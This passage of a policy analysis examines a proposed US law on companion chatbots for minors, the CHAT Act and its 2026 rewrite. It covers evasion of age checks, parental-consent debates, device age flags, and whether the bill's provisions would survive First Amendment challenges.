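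The signatories also predicted that users would get around the checks. They pointed to Britain, where people rushed to virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, after the Online Safety Act's age rules took effect in July 2025. According to the R Street Institute letter, Proton VPN reported a 1,400% surge in new registrations in the "first days", and NordVPN a 1,000% increase in purchases. Proton's announcement described a jump within minutes of the rules taking effect, so the figure measures an initial spike, not a lasting change. Neither percentage shows how many people signed up or how many were children.

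A VPN would help an American teenager avoid an age check only if the chatbot company limited its checks to visitors who appeared to be in the United States. A company could prevent this by checking everyone, though foreign users might object.

The bigger problem may be users moving to a different service. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from New York University's CSMaP, cites evidence from pornography laws in Louisiana and other states, where some users turned to VPNs and others to sites that ignored the rules. In Britain, visitor numbers at non-compliant sites rose sharply in the month after the rules took effect. The paper warns that chatbot laws could likewise push children towards foreign providers or open models they can run on their own computers.

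That is a prediction, because the evidence is about pornography sites. A teenager attached to a particular character may be less willing to switch than someone looking for a video. But the bill would have little effect on teenagers who did switch. It covers foreign companies that serve Americans, but neither version provides for blocking sites that refuse to comply. If a teenager ran a model on a home computer, there might be no company to check their age or alert a parent.

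### Whether parents should be gatekeepers

Some critics object to the parent's role itself. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, which signed the coalition letter, argued in Reason's *Lawmakers Want To Shield Kids From AI Chatbots* that the 2025 bill could keep teenagers from useful therapy tools because it treats "therapeutic communication" as a form of companionship.

The article supported this with two studies, neither of which tested teenagers. In one, scores on an anxiety scale fell 30% among Ukrainian women with anxiety disorders who used a chatbot daily, and 45% among those in conventional psychotherapy. In the other, AI companions relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. These results make it plausible that some teenagers would benefit from a chatbot, but they do not show that teenagers are better off using one without a parent's knowledge.

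A stronger objection concerns privacy within the family. Ambrose argued that many young people turn to chatbots to discuss sexuality, health or relationships because they feel unsafe raising them at home. Ambrose was criticizing the conversation logs in Cruz's CHATBOT Act, but the argument also applies to the CHAT Act's rules on consent and alerts. Under the 2025 bill, a teenager with a hostile parent would need that parent's permission, and both versions require companies to alert parents to suicidal talk even if the parent is causing the distress. Neither lets a company contact another trusted adult instead. Ambrose did support referring children in crisis to professional help, and counted the CHAT Act among the bills that do this.

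EFF criticized the CHATBOT Act for extending COPPA's model of parental permission to older teenagers. It pointed out that a 17-year-old does not need permission to borrow a library book or use Wikipedia, and argued that they should not need it to ask an AI assistant for the same information. The 2025 CHAT Act also covers older teenagers, since it requires parental consent for everyone under 18. The library comparison is convincing for an assistant that helps with homework, but less so for an app that plays a teenager's girlfriend, which is closer to what Husted was trying to regulate.

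EFF's other main criticism of the CHATBOT Act, that it would create a "valuable vault" of teenagers' conversations for hackers and litigants, mostly does not apply to the CHAT Act. The 2025 CHAT Act gives parents alerts but no transcripts. The rewrite is less clear because its controls must let parents "monitor" use, which could mean anything from seeing the hours spent to reading every message. But it also nearly bans memory in companion chatbots and lets minors delete their conversations, which both make a permanent archive less likely.

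The free-market Pelican Institute, another signatory of the coalition letter, considers the law unnecessary. Its *Age Verification Comes for Artificial Intelligence* argues that OpenAI and Meta already let parents link their accounts to their children's and restrict content, without the privacy risks of mandatory age checks. But the argument covers only these two large companies, not the smaller companion apps. Voluntary linking also helps only if parents know their child uses the chatbot.

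Husted responds that parents cannot protect children from something they do not know about. In 2025 his office said that requiring consent would prevent minors from using companion chatbots without their parents' agreement, a position that Count on Mothers endorsed. By 2026 the aim was to "keep parents informed". The revised bill addresses some of the criticism by dropping the parent's veto, but a child could defeat the new aim too by lying about their age or giving a false contact.

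### Setting a child's age on the device

Ambrose instead proposes a "trustworthy child flag". Congress would require operating system makers to offer parents a setting that marks a device's user as a child. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content. Parents would set it once per device, and adults would not have to prove anything. The proposal avoids most of the privacy objection, but it protects only children whose parents turn the flag on, and it would not notify parents if a child had talked about suicide.

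Kim has introduced a related bill, the Digital Age Assurance Act, which he announced a few days before the CHAT Act 2.0 in Office of Sen. Andy Kim's *Senators Kim, Schiff, Lummis, Barrasso Introduce Bill to Protect Children Online* (2026). Unlike Ambrose's optional flag, the bill would require operating-system providers to collect users' ages and share them with app developers. According to Free Speech Coalition's *Digital Age Assurance Act of 2026*, a summary by the adult industry's trade association, the system would ask for a birth date when someone sets up a device account and pass on only an age bracket.

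The highest bracket is 17 and over, so a chatbot company that received this signal could not tell a 17-year-old, whom the CHAT Act 2.0 treats as a minor, from an adult. It would still have to ask for a date of birth.

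## Would the bill survive a First Amendment challenge?

Few critics have made a constitutional case against Husted's bill itself. The TPA Coalition (2025) did not raise free speech in its letter, although one signatory, NetChoice, regularly sues states over similar laws. The coalition cited two First Amendment cases about age checks, but only to illustrate the risk of hacking. Reason did call the 2025 bill an attempt to "regulate speech" through age checks. Sparzynski and Frei expected disputes over the limits on sexual content and the notice that a chatbot is not human, though they noted child protection might justify such rules.

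The main civil-liberties groups, including EFF, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the free-speech organisation FIRE, do not appear to have commented on the CHAT Act by name. EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and R Street made their arguments mainly against Hawley's GUARD Act, and FIRE made its own against state bills. These arguments apply to Husted's bill only where it works in the same way as those bills.

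### How much justification the government would need

The government needs only a rational reason for a law that does not burden speech. If a law does burden speech, the test depends on whether it treats speech differently according to its content. Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that single out a subject or message. The government must then prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

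Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom argued in Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* that the GUARD Act is content-based because it singles out chatbots capable of "friendship, companionship, or therapeutic communication". Husted's definition uses the same words, so the argument also applies to the CHAT Act. A defender could reply that companionship is a function, not a topic. A companion and a search assistant can both discuss football, but the bill would cover only the companion.

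*AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026) is the fullest defence of chatbot laws. It comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump administration officials. Thayer argues that courts would probably treat a rule for all chatbots as content-neutral. The CHAT Act cannot rely on that argument because it covers only some chatbots.

The exclusions industry wanted could worsen this problem. In the Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Judge Eric Clay found an Ohio social media law content-based partly because it exempted sites where users only comment on news. The CHAT Act 2.0's exclusion for video-game bots likewise depends on which topics a bot can discuss.

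Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a court may strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds only if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A company would therefore often do better to challenge one provision, or the law's application to its own product.

### Whether chatbot output is speech

FIRE's *Same old playbook, new target* bases First Amendment protection for chatbots on the rights of people, not of the machine. FIRE argued that developers express themselves through a chatbot's design and users through the wording of their prompts. Jung added that minors have a right to receive information.

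Federal judge Anne Conway was not persuaded by similar arguments in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old who killed himself after using Character.AI. In May 2025 Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Thayer explained that her position rests on the difference between an algorithm that removes posts a company dislikes, which carries out the company's decision to exclude a message, and a language model, which may produce sentences nobody decided to say.

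Conway refused to dismiss the case at an early stage but did not resolve the question. Google and Character.AI settled lawsuits in January 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported. Garcia's was among them, so no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

In August 2026 another judge took a similar view of social media. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reported that the judge considered personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' interests rather than free speech. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because a chatbot composes new sentences in a style its maker has shaped, rather than arranging existing posts. Elon Musk's xAI has sued Colorado over its AI law, and Baker Botts, in *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, expected the case to test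 whether such design and tuning choices count as expression.

Even a judge who shared Conway's doubts would have to consider the users' own words. A teenager who writes a story with a chatbot is expressing something, whether or not the chatbot's replies count as speech. The government therefore could not safely assume that the CHAT Act would avoid First Amendment review.

### Age checks for adults

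The age checks in Husted's 2025 bill would burden every adult user. In opposing a narrowed version of the GUARD Act, EFF argued that many Americans lack current identification or a major bank account, and that others would give up the service to protect their privacy. Cato's *GUARD Act Puts Policymakers, Not Parents, in Charge of Kids' AI Use* (Huddleston and Londoño, 2026) argues that identity checks threaten anonymous speech. These objections largely apply to the 2025 bill too, but they are somewhat weaker because it does not prescribe a method of checking age, so a company might estimate a user's age without learning their name.

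Defenders would cite *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on sexually explicit websites. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, reasoning that states may keep such material from children and that checking age is an ordinary way to do so. R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* treats adult websites as a narrow exception to a general rule against blanket age checks.

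Thayer thinks *Paxton* applies beyond pornography and lets a government use "ordinary and appropriate means" to restrict a product online if it may restrict that product offline. Thayer notes that Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion mentions age checks for alcohol, tobacco and tattoos, and even for handgun licences and marriage, which involve fundamental rights. Thayer compares chatbot companies to homeowners who must fence a swimming pool because it attracts children. Thayer also argues that people value anonymity because they fear retaliation or ostracism, a fear that hardly arises when they are talking to a robot.

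Thayer acknowledges that legislators must first identify the traditional power they are exercising, and suggests protecting child consumers from unfair or deceptive practices. That might justify rules against a chatbot that pretends to be a therapist, but it is a weaker basis for checking every adult's age before a friendly conversation, which a child may lawfully have with anyone else. The point about anonymity also leaves out the company itself, which can store the conversations and later leak them.

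The Supreme Court has let states enforce broader laws while lawsuits continue, without deciding whether they are constitutional. In August 2025 it allowed a Mississippi law to take effect. NHPR's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) reported that the law requires age checks on ordinary social media sites such as Facebook and Nextdoor. No justice dissented, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025).

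The Court did the same in July 2026 for a Texas law requiring age verification and parental permission for app downloads (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). The previous month, however, federal judge John Gerrard blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules for social media because he thought they probably violated the rights of both users and companies (MediaPost, 2026, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*).

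Husted's original age check would therefore be vulnerable, though not certain to fail. The CHAT Act 2.0 would be easier to defend if users only have to type a birth date, because adults would give up little privacy and could start chatting at once. A challenger might argue that a rule so easy to evade does not protect children, but a court would probably give more weight to the smaller burden on adults.

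### Parental consent for minors

The main precedent against the consent rule is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down a California law that barred shops from selling or renting violent video games to minors, although parents could still buy the games for them. The Court applied strict scrutiny and doubted that a state could punish companies for giving children protected speech just in case their parents objected.

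Thayer relies on Justice Thomas's dissent in *Brown*, which no other justice joined. Thomas wrote that the founding generation would not have recognised a right to speak to children without going through their parents. The dissent shows how one current justice might vote, but it is not the law.

*Yost* gives Husted's supporters a better argument. In that case, the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 in June 2026 for Ohio, whose law requires children under 16 to have a parent's consent before they open social media accounts. Husted provided an affidavit supporting the law when he was the state's lieutenant governor.

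Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that the law survived. He distinguished *Brown* because Ohio did not restrict which subjects children could encounter, and because it had stronger evidence of harm, including findings by the US Surgeon General. He also reasoned that parents' involvement can itself make social media safer, and that parents "do not know what they do not know". Husted has defended the CHAT Act in much the same way.

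The decision is less helpful than the result suggests, because the three judges did not agree on the free-speech question. Only Clay held that the law passed strict scrutiny. Kevin Ritz dissented, concluding that it failed. Alice Batchelder sided with Ohio without deciding whether the consent rule satisfied the First Amendment, because she found that NetChoice had not met the requirements for challenging the whole law.

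Part of Ohio's evidence concerned adult predators who contact children, a danger that does not arise when the other party is software. Ohio's law covers only children under 16, while the CHAT Act also covers 16- and 17-year-olds. Clay also warned that his reasoning would not extend to a consent rule that imposes a value judgment about subject matter. A challenger would say the CHAT Act imposes one by requiring permission for emotional conversation but not for help with algebra.

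Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, argued that Clay misapplied *Brown* by accepting a possible connection between social media and harm when the Supreme Court had demanded a direct causal link. Calvert also thought Clay too quickly dismissed the less restrictive option of telling parents about existing safety tools. If other judges adopt Calvert's reading, Congress would need better evidence than a series of tragic cases. NetChoice is preparing to take *Yost* to the Supreme Court, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026).

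Some objections to the GUARD Act do not apply to the CHAT Act, because the GUARD Act would ban minors from AI companions outright. Huddleston and Londoño, as well as EFF, criticized the GUARD Act for having no parental consent option, and R Street wanted parents, not legislators, to decide. The 2025 CHAT Act lets parents decide whether their child may use most companion chatbots. Jung's argument about less restrictive means even helps Husted, because Jung proposed parental controls and safeguards against sexual conversations as alternatives to a ban, and the CHAT Act 2.0 requires both.

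Even so, these critics might not accept a consent rule. NetChoice's *CHATBOTS Shouldn't Be Legislative Vehicles for Government Censorship* criticized Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which also relies on parents, for imposing "ID gates" and making families document the parent-child relationship. That criticism and Mullin's objection to consent rules for older teenagers both apply fairly well to Husted's 2025 bill.

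The rewrite reduces this risk by replacing consent with alerts and parental controls. Gerrard's Nebraska ruling offers some support for that approach, because he blocked the consent rule but left in place a requirement for a dashboard where parents can monitor their child's posts and messages.

### The block on sexually explicit chatbots

The government has more power to restrict sexual material for minors than to restrict almost any other speech. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let states ban the sale to minors of some sexual material that adults could lawfully buy. Jung, who opposes the GUARD Act, accepts that sexually explicit output is probably unprotected when the user is a minor.

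Husted's bill, however, departs from the usual legal test for such material. Laws like the Texas statute in *Paxton* cover material that is "harmful to minors", meaning it appeals to a sexual interest, is patently offensive for minors and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. The bill's 2025 text instead takes its definition of "sexually explicit conduct" from the federal law on child sexual abuse images and applies it to any conversation that "describes, depicts, or encourages" such conduct, with no exception for material of serious value.

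A chatbot that discussed a frank passage in a novel, or gave a detailed answer to a 17-year-old's question about sex, might therefore count. The borrowed definition was also written for pictures. It depends partly on whether an act is "graphic", which in that law concerns what a viewer can see, so it is unclear how the definition applies to text.

*Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997) is a worrying precedent for the bill. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sending indecent material to minors online. The Court distinguished the ban from the law in *Ginsberg* partly because the *Ginsberg* law let parents buy the material for their children, exempted material with redeeming social importance and did not cover 17-year-olds. The 2025 CHAT Act has none of these limits. Parents could not lift its block, and the block would also keep minors from everything else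 the chatbot offers.

Defenders would reply that a company could offer a separate version for minors, and that the government has an unusually strong interest in stopping sexual conversations between chatbots and children. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows why the bill needs a broader definition than the one the Supreme Court has accepted. Thayer advised legislators to avoid content-based restrictions, since most AI applications do not mainly distribute obscene material.

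The CHAT Act 2.0 keeps the definition but no longer requires companies to block minors from the whole chatbot. Companies would instead have to take reasonable measures to prevent explicit communication with minors, which is close to the safeguard Jung suggested. Congress could remove much of the remaining First Amendment risk by adopting the "harmful to minors" test.

### The notice that a chatbot is not human

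The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. NetChoice (2026) argued in a complaint against Minnesota's social media warning labels that the government may not force a company to deliver its preferred message. In November 2025, federal judge William Martínez blocked a Colorado law requiring platforms to tell minors about the health effects of social media, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025).

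Requiring a notice that a chatbot is not human is much easier to defend. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Nobody disputes that a chatbot is software, whereas scientists disagree about how much social media harms teenagers. Thayer thinks a rule requiring AI systems to identify themselves would probably survive.

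The frequency of the notice is more open to challenge. The 2025 bill would require the pop-up at least every hour for every user, including an adult writing interactive fiction who knows that the other character is a machine. A company could call this unduly burdensome, and could argue that *Zauderer*, a case about advertising, does not apply to interruptions inside a story. New York and Washington require reminders only every three hours, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). Even so, the notice is probably the safest of the 2025 bill's disputed requirements.

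The CHAT Act 2.0 limits the notice to minors, which removes the objection about adults. But it also requires companion chatbots to suggest a break every 90 minutes. *Zauderer* gives that requirement less support because the suggestion is advice rather than a fact about the product.

### The new restrictions in the CHAT Act 2.0

Husted and Kim reduced the burden of age checks and consent but added rules about what a chatbot may say. Besides the ban on simulated romance with minors, the 2026 text requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from creating "emotional dependency" or "encouraging or normalizing" physical violence.

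RealClearWire's *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* (2026) argued that similar language in the GUARD Act would let Congress interfere in developers' editorial decisions. This objection is strongest against the rule on violence, which is not limited to minors. An adventure companion that narrates a heroic sword fight for an adult could be said to normalise violence, and *Brown* protects violent entertainment even for children. Limiting the rule to encouragement of real violence would make it easier to defend.

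The ban on simulated romance also depends on content, so it would probably face strict scrutiny. Teenagers are free to read love stories, and a company could argue that interactive ones deserve the same protection. The government could answer that a chatbot, unlike a novel, can declare its love to a lonely 13-year-old and tailor its words to what the child has just confessed. This argument is stronger than California's in *Brown*, but the government would still need evidence of harm.

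The near-ban on memory may survive a challenge more easily, even though it would change companion apps more. It applies whatever the child and the chatbot discuss, so a court could treat it as a content-neutral rule about design and apply intermediate scrutiny. The California ruling on personalised feeds supports that reading.

The criticism that the GUARD Act overrides parents is also relevant to the CHAT Act 2.0. A parent could not permit a companion to remember their child, even if the child were autistic and used it to practise conversation. A parent also could not allow a mental-health chatbot without a licensed professional's supervision. Jung's less restrictive alternative, parental control, would be available for both rules.

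"Emotional dependency" raises a separate problem, because the bill does not define it and a company cannot easily tell when a child's fondness for a chatbot has become dependency. *Yost* suggests that this vagueness would not invalidate the whole law, since the Sixth Circuit required NetChoice to show that Ohio's law was vague in all its applications. A company that sells simulated girlfriends would struggle to argue that the ban on romance is unclear. The maker of a general assistant would have a stronger claim, because it might not know whether the bill covered its product.
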